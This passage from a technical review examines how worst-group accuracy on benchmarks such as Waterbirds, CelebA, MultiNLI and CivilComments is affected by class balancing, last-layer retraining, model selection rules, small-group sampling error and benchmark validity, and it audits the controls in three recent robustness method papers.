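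For each held-out ratio, Hill and colleagues also correlated the WGA of the retrained networks with that of ERM. The average correlation was 0.93 on Waterbirds, close to 1.00 on CivilComments, 0.80 on MultiNLI and 0.74 on CelebA. These correlations are weaker evidence than the direction of the gains, because each is computed from only five group ratios and would also be high if retraining added the same number of points at every group ratio. On CelebA, one of the five coefficients was 0.35, while the others ranged from 0.79 to 0.93.

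More balance generally helped, but on MultiNLI, WGA dipped as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that the best mix for MultiNLI gives the large groups more than an equal share. This fits the earlier finding that group balancing did worse than group DRO on that dataset.

Repeating the study on Waterbirds and CelebA with a small Swin Transformer, a different kind of image network, gave matching results. Nobody seems to have run the same experiments on much larger or newer networks.

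#### Balance in theory

Theoretical work also supports this explanation. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, studied last-layer retraining when some of the attribute labels are wrong. Suppose the classes are equal in size and 5% of each class has the unusual background, so each rare group is 2.5% of the data. With correct labels, group balancing raises each rare group to 25%. If 5% of the background labels are wrong, half of the images labeled as rare actually belong to a common group, and by their formula each true rare group makes up only 12.6% of the data after balancing. If half of the labels are wrong, each rare group stays at 2.5%.

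Stromberg and colleagues proved that WGA falls as this share falls, until it equals the WGA of ERM. The features don't change, so in this model the entire gain comes from balance. The proof assumes unlimited data and groups whose features have the same symmetric shape, which real groups don't have. But the arithmetic applies to any dataset with very small groups, so doubts about CelebA's gender labels matter more for DFR than for ERM.

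### The "free lunch" reconsidered

Hill and colleagues found no benefit from retraining on equally skewed data when neither stage used class balancing. On all four datasets, the retrained network was worse than ERM or within one standard deviation of it, so the gains reported in 2023 still need an explanation.

On CelebA and CivilComments, last-layer retraining looks successful mostly because it was compared with the weak upsampled baseline described earlier. On CivilComments, the upsampled network scored 60.2%, below the 63.8% of the network with no balancing. In 2024, LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes in a more suitable way, and the same kind of language model reached 77.6% without retraining. The retrained network's 78% or 81% is only 0 to 3 points above that score, compared with 18 to 20 points above the upsampled baseline. On CelebA, class subsampling alone gave 74.1%, the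 same as the better of the two retrained scores, though with a newer network.

The results on Waterbirds have a different explanation. Class-balanced retraining scored 92.6% when it used half of the validation set, where each class is split evenly between the backgrounds. Moving from the training set to the validation set therefore raises the group ratio from 0.05 to 1.0, the full range of the grid, and requires no attribute labels. When the held-out data came from the training set, the same method scored 72% or 77%, but that held-out set was also smaller, with about 240 images, of which perhaps three were waterbirds on land.

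Better balance doesn't fully explain why last-layer retraining succeeds. In the "free lunch" experiment, the same class balancing worked when applied to the last layer but failed when applied to the full network. Balance also doesn't explain why retraining on examples the network had already seen did nothing. A likely reason is that the network classifies almost all of those examples correctly, so class weights have little effect. If so, the held-out data need to be new to the network as well as better balanced.

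### Balancing groups without labels

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) also refits the last layer without attribute labels, and it does so on a fifth of the ordinary training set. In Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, each held-out example *i* gets the weight

$$\mu_i \;\propto\; \beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the first network gave to the correct class, and $\beta_{y_i}$ is one divided by the size of the example's class. With γ = 0, only $\beta$ is left and AFR is simply class-balanced retraining. With γ = 4.4, an example that the network got completely wrong counts about 80 times as much as one it got completely right.

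ERM makes most of its errors on mismatched backgrounds, so weighting by error has much of the same effect as weighting by group. On Waterbirds, class balancing alone would leave each rare group with about 2.5% of the weight. With γ = 4.4, AFR gave the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31%. Hill and colleagues call this implicit group balancing, and it explains how AFR reached 90.4% on Waterbirds with held-out data as skewed as the training set.

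The method worked less well on CelebA, where Qiu and colleagues found no value of γ that came close to equal group weights. The first network also makes many errors on blond women, who far outnumber blond men, so most of the extra weight goes to them. WGA was 82.0%, compared with 86% when they used the true groups to set the weights. They also trained a small network to find the best possible weighting from the class label and the first network's prediction, but it couldn't balance the groups either. No weighting based on those two inputs can distinguish a blond man from a blond woman if the first network's predictions for them are the same.

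Qiu and colleagues also report that AFR's score on CelebA barely changed as γ varied. If that holds down to γ = 0, nearly all of AFR's 35-point lead over the ERM score they list comes from class balancing. On MultiNLI, the classes are already equal, so AFR's gain over ERM, from 67.9% to 73.4%, can't come from class proportions. They took both ERM scores from an earlier paper and tuned AFR with attribute labels.

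### What retraining can still do

Last-layer retraining is still useful. With class balancing, it can repair a badly balanced network using a small fraction of the compute needed to train it again. LaBonte and colleagues found that with balanced retraining, it makes little difference whether the original network was trained with class balancing. CelebA scores were 73.7% when it was and 71.1% when it wasn't. Someone with a large model can therefore correct it after training. *ProME* builds on this by refitting the last layer of every saved version of a network before choosing one, because a version that scores poorly before the repair may be the best after it.

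Some results don't fit the balance explanation well. Hill and colleagues list three combinations of balancing methods, one on CelebA and two on CivilComments, in which the retrained network beat every ERM network by at least one standard deviation. They suggest that the particular examples in the held-out set may matter. Chance could also explain these results, since they tried 16 combinations per dataset with three runs each.

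The results of the 2023 paper's other method, selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), are harder to explain by balance. SELF adjusts the last layer on at most 500 held-out examples. One variant picks the examples on which the finished network disagrees most with an earlier version of itself. On CelebA, only about 2% of the selected faces were blond men, compared with 1% in the full held-out set, yet WGA was 83.9%, ten points above class-balanced retraining. LaBonte and colleagues concluded that group balance alone does not fully explain the performance of last-layer retraining. But they tuned SELF with attribute labels and did not tune class-balanced retraining, so tuning may account for part of the ten-point gap.

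### When the features are missing

All of these methods assume that ERM has learned the relevant features. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the limits of that assumption on images with a 0 or a 1 in the top half and the object to classify in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the class, the networks relied on it completely and had a WGA of zero. A new last layer could still recover the right answer if the object was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably if it was a car or a truck, which is much harder to recognize than a 0 or a 1. The recovery worked again when as few as 1% of the training images broke the pattern.

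A single feature can also mix the two kinds of information. Le and colleagues inspected individual neurons in the skin-cancer network and found that some responded to the spot, some to the colored patch, and some to the spot unless a patch was present, in which case they responded to the patch. DFR set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero, including those of neurons that responded only to the patch, but it kept some of the mixed neurons. Refitting the last layer can't separate the two signals within a neuron. This evidence comes from heat maps of a few examples, which Le and colleagues warn may be inaccurate.

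Hill and colleagues do not explain why ERM learns the relevant features at all when a misleading one would suffice, or exactly how a better group ratio shifts the last layer's weight from the misleading feature to the relevant ones.

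## How much do validation choices and small groups move the score?

A published worst-group accuracy (WGA) is the score of one model that researchers picked from dozens or hundreds of candidates. They run a training method with many settings, save each run at several points, and keep the version that does best on a validation set. The metric they use to choose can matter more than the training method. The choice and the final score may also each depend on fewer than 200 worst-group examples.

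### Choosing by average accuracy

Idrissi and colleagues selected the models in their main comparison by validation WGA, which requires attribute labels. They then repeated the selection using average validation accuracy, which can be computed without those labels. The table shows the resulting test WGA, averaged over the four datasets.

| Method | Chosen by validation WGA | Chosen by average accuracy | Loss in points |
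|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 57.9% | 15.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1% | 54.4% | 19.7 |
| Class upsampling | 76.2% | 63.1% | 13.1 |
| Class subsampling | 69.6% | 45.2% | 24.4 |
| Group upsampling | 78.4% | 61.2% | 17.2 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8% | 68.4% | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% | 14.9 |

The losses range from 10 to 24 points, whereas the best method in the first column beats ERM by only 7. ERM with attribute labels only for validation (73.5%) beats group DRO with labels for the whole training set but none for validation (65.6%). Idrissi and colleagues conclude that attribute labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. The comparison is a little artificial, since anyone with labelled training data could set some of it aside for validation.

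Average accuracy is a bad criterion for choosing a model because small groups barely affect it. Blond men make up 0.9% of CelebA's validation set, so a 20-point gain for them adds only 0.18 points to the average, less than a quarter-point gain for people who are not blond. Average accuracy also favors models that rarely predict the rare class. In the earlier worked example, removing the class term raised WGA from 36% to 69% but cut average accuracy from 92% to 82%, so selecting by average accuracy would have rejected the model with the higher WGA.

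### Why worst-class accuracy often works

Yang and colleagues looked for a stopping rule that needs no attribute labels. They applied each rule to models trained with many methods and compared the WGA at the chosen stopping point with the WGA at the best one according to the test set. The table shows the average drop in points. Balanced accuracy is the average of the class accuracies, and the area under the ROC curve measures how well a model ranks examples, regardless of its threshold.

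| Stopping rule | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 0.8 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1.3 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 2.6 | 12.2 | 4.4 | 8.2 | 6.7 |
| Average accuracy | 7.2 | 18.6 | 3.7 | 13.7 | 10.2 |

Selecting models by worst-class accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 2.4 points on average, and by only 1.8 on the six datasets that Yang and colleagues highlight. Selecting by average accuracy lowered it by 10.2 points. On the four datasets here, the loss from using average accuracy rises with class imbalance. It is smallest on MultiNLI, followed by Waterbirds, CivilComments (in the SubpopBench version) and CelebA.

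The threshold seems to explain much of this. A checkpoint can rank faces well by how likely they are to be blond and still have too high a threshold for predicting "blond". Choosing checkpoints by area under the curve, which doesn't reflect this error, lowered the CelebA score by 12.2 points, while choosing by balanced accuracy, which does, lowered it by 4.4. Choosing by class accuracy is therefore a mild form of class balancing, applied after training.

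It helps blond men because a lower threshold raises accuracy for everyone in the rare class. But the accuracy of that class depends almost entirely on women. With the group sizes in CelebA's validation set, accuracy on the blond class is

$$A_{\text{blond}} = 0.94\,A_{\text{blond women}} + 0.06\,A_{\text{blond men}}$$

Suppose one checkpoint correctly classifies 90% of blond women and 50% of blond men, and another correctly classifies 88% and 70%. If men are 6% of the blond class, the first checkpoint has the higher class accuracy, 87.6% against 86.9%, although it is 20 points worse for men. Worst-class accuracy can be used to choose a good threshold, but it barely reflects differences between women and men with the same hair color.

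Waterbirds is easier because its validation set splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds. A 10-point drop for waterbirds on land lowers accuracy on all waterbirds by 5 points. If the validation set had the training set's proportions, the same drop would lower it by only half a point. So the rule uses information about the groups even without attribute labels, because of how Sagawa and colleagues built the split.

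MultiNLI has neither advantage. Its classes are equal in size, and entailments with negation make up only 2.2% of the validation entailments. If accuracy on them fell by 10 points, accuracy on the class would fall by 0.2 points. Worst-class accuracy would not change at all if the model did worse on neutral pairs, because it is the accuracy of the lowest class alone. The measured loss of 1.9 points is small mainly because the stopping point mattered less on MultiNLI, where choosing it by average accuracy lowered the score by only 3.7 points.

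#### The limits of the 1.8-point figure

The table covers only the decision of when to stop training. The choice of training settings can lower the score much more. For example, Just Train Twice never trains on attribute labels, so its scores in the two settings that Yang and colleagues report differ only because of model selection. On CelebA, it scored 70.0% when they chose models by test WGA and 48.3% when they chose by worst-class validation accuracy. On CivilComments, the scores were 64.3% and 51.0%. The CelebA drop is uncertain because the 70.0% varied by 10 points between runs, but ERM dropped by only 5.0 points on CelebA and 0.5 on CivilComments. Just Train Twice probably drops more because it has two additional hyperparameters, and class accuracy is a poor guide for choosing them.

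LaBonte and colleagues got a more encouraging result in a narrower test. They used worst-class accuracy to choose among class subsampling, upsampling, upweighting and their mixture method. On Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, this led to the same method and mixing ratio as using validation WGA. However, all the candidates balance the classes, and the other training settings were fixed. The test also left out MultiNLI, the dataset where worst-class accuracy is least informative.

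### The error from a small test group

Even a perfectly chosen model gets an imprecise score if its worst group is small. If a model's true accuracy on a group is *p* and the test set has *n* independent examples of that group, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For CelebA's 180 blond men and an accuracy of 85%, the standard error is 2.7 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 80% to 90%. The table gives the standard error for the smallest group in each dataset, also at 85% accuracy. At 70% accuracy, the standard errors would be 28% larger.

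| Dataset | Smallest validation group | Standard error | Smallest test group | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 133 | 3.1 points | 642 | 1.4 points |
| CelebA | 182 | 2.6 points | 180 | 2.7 points |
| MultiNLI | 613 | 1.4 points | 886 | 1.2 points |
| CivilComments (merged) | 2,111 | 0.8 points | 6,455 | 0.4 points |

The true error for CelebA is probably larger, because the dataset has about 20 photographs per person. The 180 test photographs may show far fewer than 180 men, and a model that misclassifies one photograph of a man is likely to misclassify others of him.

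The "±" in published tables usually leaves out sampling error. Yang and colleagues list DFR on CelebA at 90.4% ± 0.1. The 0.1 measures how much the score varied between three training runs, all tested on the same 180 photographs. The sampling error at that accuracy is 2.2 points, and more training runs would not reduce it.

Comparing two methods on the same photographs removes some of the sampling error, since both tend to fail on the same difficult faces. If two equally accurate models disagree on *d* of the *n* images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about √*d*/*n*. With 20 disagreements among 180 photographs of blond men, the standard error is 2.5 points. In the 2021 comparison, group DRO led group subsampling on CelebA by 1.3 points, or roughly two photographs.

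### The lowest of several noisy scores

WGA is a minimum, and random error pushes a minimum down. Suppose a model has the same true accuracy *a* on two groups. By chance, one measured accuracy will come out lower than the other, and WGA reports that one. If the two errors are independent and normal, with standard errors σ₁ and σ₂, the expected score is

$$E[\text{WGA}] = a - \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}{2\pi}}$$

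For the two groups of waterbirds at 85% accuracy, the score is too low by 0.8 points on the test set and 1.7 points on the smaller validation set. For CelebA's blond women and blond men, the score is too low by 1.1 points on the test set, and nearly all of that error comes from the men.

More groups make the bias larger. In the sixteen-group version of CivilComments, a model that was right on exactly 70% of the toxic comments about each identity would score about 1.8 points too low if the sampling errors for the eight identities were independent. They are not quite independent, because the groups overlap.

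The bias nearly disappears when one group's accuracy is far below the rest, because chance then rarely changes which group is lowest. An ERM model with 60% accuracy on blond men and 90% on blond women gets a nearly unbiased score. When a method brings the groups level, taking the minimum lowers its score by about a point, so WGA slightly understates the advantage of such methods.

### The best of many runs

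Choosing the model with the highest validation score inflates that score. If 16 models all had a true accuracy of 85% on blond men and made independent errors, the highest validation score would be about 4.7 points too high on average. With 50 models, as in Idrissi and colleagues' search, it would be 6 points too high. These are upper limits, because the models are all scored on the same 182 validation photographs and make some of the same errors. Testing many checkpoints of each run adds to the inflation.

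The inflated validation score does not carry over to a separate test set, but the selected model may not be the best one. On CelebA, the ERM setting that Idrissi and colleagues chose scored 79.7% on the test set, about one point below another of their top five, which scored 80.8%.

Selecting models on the test set inflates the published score. Yang and colleagues did this deliberately in the setting where all attributes are known, to estimate the best possible result for each method. Their scores in that setting, such as 89.0% for group DRO on CelebA, are therefore probably somewhat optimistic. Papers that reprint them as ordinary baselines give those baselines a small advantage.

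#### Two validation examples per group

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five ways of repairing a biased image classifier, including DFR and group DRO, when validation groups are tiny. Most of their datasets had equal classes, 800 training images and 200 validation images, with eight training images and two validation images in each small group. They argue that data this scarce are realistic in fields such as medicine, and that earlier studies made tuning look too easy.

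A group with two examples can only have a measured accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right half the time has a 25% chance of getting both examples right, so at least one of 20 such models almost certainly will. A model that is right 90% of the time has a 19% chance of getting at least one wrong. Delzer and Bender chose models by the average of the four group accuracies, and one photograph from such a small group changes that average by 12.5 points.

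In the detailed results for two of the repair methods, validation scores were consistently too high and sometimes led to choosing the wrong model. One of these methods removes the direction representing the misleading attribute from a chosen layer of the network. On a version of CelebA's blond-hair task, the first layer had the best validation score, but the sixth gave the best test result. On synthetic images of a square against a plain background, choosing by validation score gave the right layer. Two examples are enough to represent such a simple group but too few to cover the variety among blond men.

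The problem persisted on a medical dataset of ovarian follicles, where the small groups had more than two validation examples. The chosen version of the same method had an average group accuracy of 76.6% on the test set, and changing one setting would have raised it to 81.1%. When Delzer and Bender replaced the true attribute labels with automatically generated ones, another method's validation and test scores on this dataset were not meaningfully related.

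Their own test results also have wide margins of error. On one version of the CelebA task, WGA was 38.2% for the uncorrected network, 35.8% after DFR and 39.4% after group DRO. The smallest test group had 165 photographs, so the gap between DFR and group DRO is six photographs, and the standard error is nearly 4 points. They trained only one network per dataset version, so the results don't show how much the scores would vary with a different starting network. Results on the standard CelebA benchmark, which has 182 blond men for validation, are much less fragile, but their sampling error still exceeds many of the differences between methods.

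### Two ERM baselines, 22 points apart

Sampling error cannot explain the largest disagreements between papers. On CelebA, Idrissi and colleagues report a WGA of 79.7% for ERM, while Yang and colleagues report 57.6%. Both used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and the same training, validation and test splits.

| Dataset | Idrissi and colleagues, chosen by validation WGA | Yang and colleagues, chosen by worst-class accuracy | Yang and colleagues, chosen by test WGA |
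|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 79.7% | 57.6% | 62.6% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 66.4% | 66.8% |
| CivilComments (different versions) | 61.3% | 63.2% | 63.7% |

The selection rule alone accounts for only about 5 of the 22 points in the CelebA gap. The last column shows that even when Yang and colleagues used the test set to choose a model, their best ERM model scored 62.6%. The other 17 points must come from differences in the candidate models.

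The two searches covered different settings. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay. Their five best ERM settings for CelebA all used a strong weight decay of 0.1 and scored between 75.4% and 80.8%, so the 79.7% was not a single lucky result. Yang and colleagues tried 16 combinations and list only learning rate and batch size as the settings they varied for ERM on images.

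Training length also differed. Yang and colleagues ran 30,000 updates with batches of 64 to 128 images, which amounts to 12 to 24 passes through CelebA. Idrissi and colleagues allowed 60 passes, and the ERM model they chose came from about the 40th.

No experiment changed one difference while holding the other fixed, so neither is a proven cause. Strong weight decay is not enough by itself, since ERM scored 37.8% when Sagawa and colleagues used a much stronger penalty than usual in 2019. A wider search also makes more good candidates available for selection, so the effects of tuning and selection can't simply be added up.

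On Waterbirds, model selection explains none of the 16-point gap. The ERM model that Idrissi and colleagues selected had trained for 257 passes in batches of four images, or about 309,000 updates, while Yang and colleagues made 5,000 updates with much larger batches. On MultiNLI, where both teams fine-tuned BERT, the baselines are almost the same.

The CelebA gap is larger than most improvements that papers claim. The seven methods that Idrissi and colleagues tested fall within 11 points of each other on that dataset. Group DRO scored 86.9% in their study and 89.0% in the best case of Yang and colleagues, but its gain over ERM was 7 points in the first study and 26 in the second. Published ERM scores on CelebA range from 34.5% (Seo and Han) to 79.7%.

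ERM probably varies more because its objective doesn't specifically optimize for the worst group, so WGA depends heavily on incidental settings. The 2021 results fit this explanation. On CelebA, the five best settings for ERM spanned 5.4 points, compared with 0.8 for group DRO.

### Three averages for the same model

Papers also differ in how they compute average accuracy on Waterbirds, which they usually print next to WGA. LaBonte and colleagues follow Sagawa and colleagues in weighting each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training set. This makes the result comparable with the averages for the other datasets, whose test sets have nearly the same mix of groups as their training sets. Other papers report the plain average over the test set.

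The choice can change whether a robustness method appears to lower or raise average accuracy. The averages below use the group accuracies that Le and colleagues reported for ERM and DFR on Waterbirds.

| Weighting of the groups | ERM | DFR | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of the training set | 98.1% | 95.3% | −2.8 points |
| Shares of the test set | 91.2% | 93.5% | +2.3 points |
| Equal weights | 88.9% | 93.7% | +4.8 points |

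With training weights, DFR lowers average accuracy somewhat but raises worst-group accuracy. With either of the other weightings, it raises both. This explains why published results seem to conflict. Kirichenko and colleagues report that DFR lowers average accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.1% to 94.2%, while in Yang and colleagues' results the plain average rises from 84.1% to 92.3%.

The term "adjusted" is also used in two ways. Yang and colleagues use "adjusted accuracy" for the version with equal weights, but in descriptions of Waterbirds, "adjusted" usually means using weights from the training set. The two accuracies differ by 9 points for the ERM model in the table.

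## Can these benchmarks tell a robust method from a rebalanced one?

Worst-group accuracy (WGA) alone cannot tell a robust method from a rebalanced one. On CelebA and CivilComments, correcting the class proportions can produce most of the gain that researchers credit to robustness. It produces less of the gain on Waterbirds and none on MultiNLI. A few extra measurements would separate the two explanations, but three method papers from 2025 and 2026 include few of them.

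### Three tests of a benchmark

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that methods that do well on one benchmark often do not do well on others, which suggests that WGA does not measure a single quality. In the scores that Yang and colleagues had published, results on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated. DFR scored best on Waterbirds and second worst on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in settings such as grass, water or dim light. The methods' scores were about equally spread out on Waterbirds and NICO++, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points, so the disagreement does not come from one of them having become too easy.

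Bell and colleagues then proposed three properties that a valid benchmark for spurious correlations should have. ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others, which they measure by the standard deviation of its group accuracies. Different methods should get different WGA, which they measure by the standard deviation across methods. And a benchmark's results should agree most with those of benchmarks that pose a similar problem, which is called convergent validity.

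Testing the third property requires a measure of the problem that a benchmark poses. Mutual information is not enough, because it ignores how easily a network can detect the attribute or the class. They therefore defined a statistic that depends on the network:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}} \mid X_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}}, M_{RW})}{P(Y_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}} \mid X_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}}, M_{ERM})}$$

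*X* and *Y* are the inputs and correct labels of the worst group in the test set. $M_{ERM}$ is a network trained with ERM. $M_{RW}$ is the same network trained with each example's loss divided by the size of its group, so that all groups have equal total weight. K is high if reweighting makes the correct labels in the worst group much more probable. The published values are presumably averages per example. If so, CelebA's K of 2.39 means that the probability of the correct label for a worst-group face is typically about 11 times higher under the reweighted network than under the ERM network.

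For each benchmark, Bell and colleagues correlated the methods' scores with their scores on every other benchmark, and measured how quickly the correlation fell as the difference in K grew. A convergent validity of 0.41 means the correlation falls by about 0.41 for each unit of difference in K. A value near zero means K does not predict how strongly scores on two benchmarks correlate.

They also built two new datasets with exactly the same group sizes as Waterbirds. Citybirds has urban and rural backgrounds and had the same K as Waterbirds. Animals vs. Plants, where the attribute is whether a photograph comes from Asia or Europe, had a K of only 0.22. A simple classifier could not infer that attribute from a pretrained network's features.

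The last column of the table gives the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest class sizes, which is the class term from the earlier formula. This column is not from the paper.

| Benchmark | Spread across groups under ERM, in points | Spread across methods, in points | Convergent validity | K | Log of class ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
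| Waterbirds | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 | 0.22 | 1.20 |
| CivilComments | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.55 |
| MultiNLI | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 | −0.15 | 0.00 |

MultiNLI is the only one of the four standard benchmarks that fails any test, and the test it fails is for convergent validity. Bell and colleagues do not fault the dataset itself, which its creators built for another purpose.

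The case against MultiNLI has a weakness, however. K depends on the network, and Bell and colleagues used ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, so, as they note, K values from the two cannot be compared. Yet nearly all the benchmarks used to calculate MultiNLI's convergent validity are image datasets. CivilComments is the only other text benchmark, and one comparison is not enough to fit a trend. The 0.30 figure for CivilComments has the same weakness.

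### Does K measure the correlation or the class imbalance?

K compares ERM with a network that gives every group equal weight. Each class in CelebA has two groups, so weighting the groups equally also weights the classes equally. A high K could therefore partly reflect class imbalance. Bell and colleagues do not discuss this objection, and neither the objection nor the calculation below comes from a published source.

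The earlier worked example shows how large the effect could be. In it, the log odds of "blond" for blond men were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. Their mean was −0.74 under ERM and 2 after removing both the attribute term and the class term. Averaging the log probability of the correct label over each distribution gives a K of 1.12. K would be 0.59 if the model ignored gender but the classes kept CelebA's ratio, and 0.29 if the classes were equal but the model used gender as before. In this example, class imbalance alone contributes about twice as much to K as the use of gender alone.

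The measured values are compatible with this concern. CelebA has greater class imbalance than Waterbirds and a higher K, even though its attribute is much less strongly associated with the class. Of the text benchmarks, CivilComments has greater class imbalance and a higher K than MultiNLI.

For Waterbirds, though, there is good evidence that K mostly reflects the background. Animals vs. Plants has the same class ratio, but its K is only a sixth as large. That task may be easier, which would reduce the effect of the class ratio. But K also fell on Waterbirds itself when Bell and colleagues hid the backgrounds under noise or replaced them with plain gray, neither of which changes the class ratio.

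CelebA lacks an equally clear check. In altered versions of the dataset, K rose as the link between hair and gender grew stronger, so it does respond to the correlation. These versions all had the same number of images, but Bell and colleagues do not say whether they had the same class ratio. They also calculated K with group DRO instead of reweighting and got nearly the same values, with a correlation of 0.97, but this does not answer the objection because group DRO can also correct class proportions. Replacing the ERM network in the formula with a class-balanced one would answer it, since K would then measure only what group balancing adds.

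### Should researchers use CelebA at all?

CelebA passes all three tests, but Bell and colleagues hold the "firm view", on ethical grounds, that it "should not be used for benchmarking". The benchmark relies on a binary gender label that an outside annotator assigned from a photograph, and they argue that this reinforces ideas about gender that can harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people.

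The objection does not depend on how well CelebA measures robustness, so better labels or a larger test set would not answer it. There are also technical reasons to rely less on CelebA, including that its hair labels are inconsistent, its test set has only 180 photographs of blond men, and its scores depend heavily on the threshold. Researchers still use it, including in all three method papers examined below.

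### Controls that separate the explanations

The most direct control is a class-balanced baseline: the same network, trained with equal class proportions and tuned as thoroughly as the new method. If the new method scores no higher, its score is not evidence of robustness beyond what class balancing provides. If it scores higher, the threshold may still be the reason, because equal class weights lead to a threshold that may not be the best one for WGA. On MultiNLI, this baseline is practically the same as ERM, so it adds no information.

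Comparing methods across thresholds tests whether a gain comes only from a shifted threshold. Class-specific scaling, for example, gives every method its own best threshold. A method that still leads on CelebA must rank the images better, but it may have learned to recognize blond hair more reliably without relying any less on gender.

Per-group accuracies show the direction of each change. In the worked example, removing the class term raised accuracy in both blond groups, while removing the attribute term moved their accuracies in opposite directions. Anyone who calculates WGA already has these accuracies. However, they cannot distinguish a model that ignores gender from one that has separate thresholds for women and men, since the two can produce identical accuracies.

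It is useful to report precision alongside recall because a lower threshold does not easily explain a rise in both, as the worked example showed. A fall in precision is harder to interpret, since a model can stop using gender and also lower its threshold.

The strongest evidence comes from varying the class ratio and the group ratio separately, as Li and colleagues did with remade versions of Waterbirds and Hill and colleagues did when testing last-layer retraining. If a gain persists when the classes are equal, class balancing cannot explain it. But researchers can vary both ratios freely only in data they construct, and a method that works on pasted birds or colored digits may not work on faces. To change the ratios in CelebA, they have to discard images because they cannot add blond men.

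### The controls in three recent papers

Three method papers from 2025 and 2026 show how these controls apply in practice. The sample is small and was not chosen at random, so the results can't be generalized to the field.

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* introduces the reweighting method POTER. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, by Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), proposes neural classification trees, which divide each class into an "easy" branch for training examples that a briefly trained network classifies correctly and a "hard" branch for the rest. Each branch has its own output, and the highest output determines the predicted class. Park and colleagues' method, SCER, penalizes a classifier for relying on differences between attribute values within a class.

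The table covers each paper's main benchmark results.

| Control | POTER | Neural classification trees | SCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced baseline | No | No | Probably one |
| Comparison across thresholds | No | On skin photographs only | No |
| Accuracy for every group | No | No | No |
| Precision | No | No | No |
| Group ratio varied with nearly equal classes | On colored digits | No | On colored digits |

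#### POTER

POTER has a setting for each class's share of the total weight, and by default the shares are equal. Restoring the original class proportions would show how much of POTER's score depends on class balance. The paper mentions this option but gives no results for it. It also asserts that class balancing alone cannot recover the rare groups in Waterbirds and CelebA. The earlier comparison with a simpler weighting supports that claim on Waterbirds, but the claim has no such support on CelebA.

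The experiment on colored digits is better evidence. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, two classes of nearly equal size, and color is the misleading attribute. As the share of training digits with the "wrong" color fell from 20% to 1%, POTER's WGA fell only from 98.4% to 95.1%. Class balancing cannot explain why WGA stayed so high. However, the experiment includes no other method for comparison.

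#### SCER

Park and colleagues ran a similar experiment that included other methods. When 80% of the training digits had the expected color, SCER scored 73.6% and group DRO 73.1%. At 99%, SCER scored 56.0% and group DRO 38.7%. The two classes differ in size by only about 3%, so class proportions can't explain SCER's lead.

Their full results on the standard benchmarks include several methods they label as class imbalance methods. One, simple reweighting, almost certainly balanced groups rather than classes, like the resampling baseline discussed earlier. Another, Balanced Softmax, adjusts a network's outputs for class frequencies. If it used only class counts, as its definition implies, it serves as a class-balanced baseline.

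| Benchmark | ERM | Balanced Softmax | SCER | Share of SCER's gain that Balanced Softmax achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 62.6% | 83.3% | 91.4% | 72% |
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 74.1% | 91.2% | 23% |

Seo and Han found a similar contrast between the two datasets when they changed only the threshold. SCER still beats Balanced Softmax by 8 points on CelebA, so class correction does not explain all of its gain. SCER also uses attribute labels in training, which a correction based on class counts does not need.

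#### Neural classification trees

On CelebA, Garg and colleagues report a WGA of 86.1%, compared with 40.3% for an ERM baseline that they took from an earlier paper. LaBonte and colleagues reached 74.1% with class subsampling. Measured against that score, the gain would be 12 points instead of 46, though the two studies used different networks.

Worst-group accuracy was 23.7% after the first round of training and 86.1% after the second. The first round trained only the output layers, for a single epoch. The second trained the whole network for up to 50 epochs and drew equal numbers of images from each of the four branches. Since each class has two branches, this also equalized the classes. Training an ordinary network with the same class proportions would show how much the branches themselves contribute.

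The method sent most test examples from two rare groups to the hard branch of their class: 73% of the men in the blond class and 82% of the landbirds on water. This is evidence that the method separates examples by more than their class, but it does not show that the separation caused the gain in WGA.

For skin photographs, where the misleading attribute is again a colored patch, Garg and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which does not depend on the threshold. Only 9.6% of the training images show cancer. On all test images, the AUC was 0.957 for ERM and 0.959 for the new method. On images without patches, it was 0.922 and 0.924. Both differences are within the variation between runs. These results show that a method with a large lead in WGA on one dataset can have almost no lead in AUC on another. Because the datasets differ, they do not show that the large CelebA gain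 came from the threshold.

#### Other methods with class balancing inside

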